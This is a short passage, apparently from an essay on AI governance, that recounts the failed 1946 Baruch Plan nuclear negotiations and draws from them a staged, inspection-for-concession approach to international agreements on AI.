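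The first negotiations on nuclear weapons failed partly because each side feared a different concentration of power. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and carry out inspections in every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the Americans would give up their bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and that America's friends held most of the votes in the United Nations. It proposed banning and destroying the bombs first. The Americans refused because, after disarming, they would have had no reliable way to tell whether anyone else was building a bomb.

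Both objections were reasonable, because the plan would have given the United States and its allies great influence over the inspectorate, and the Soviet alternative would have favoured whichever country cheated first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Negotiators on AI could reduce both dangers by moving in stages. The leading country would make a concession in return for each new right of inspection, and inspectors would gain shutdown power only after showing that they could detect a breach.
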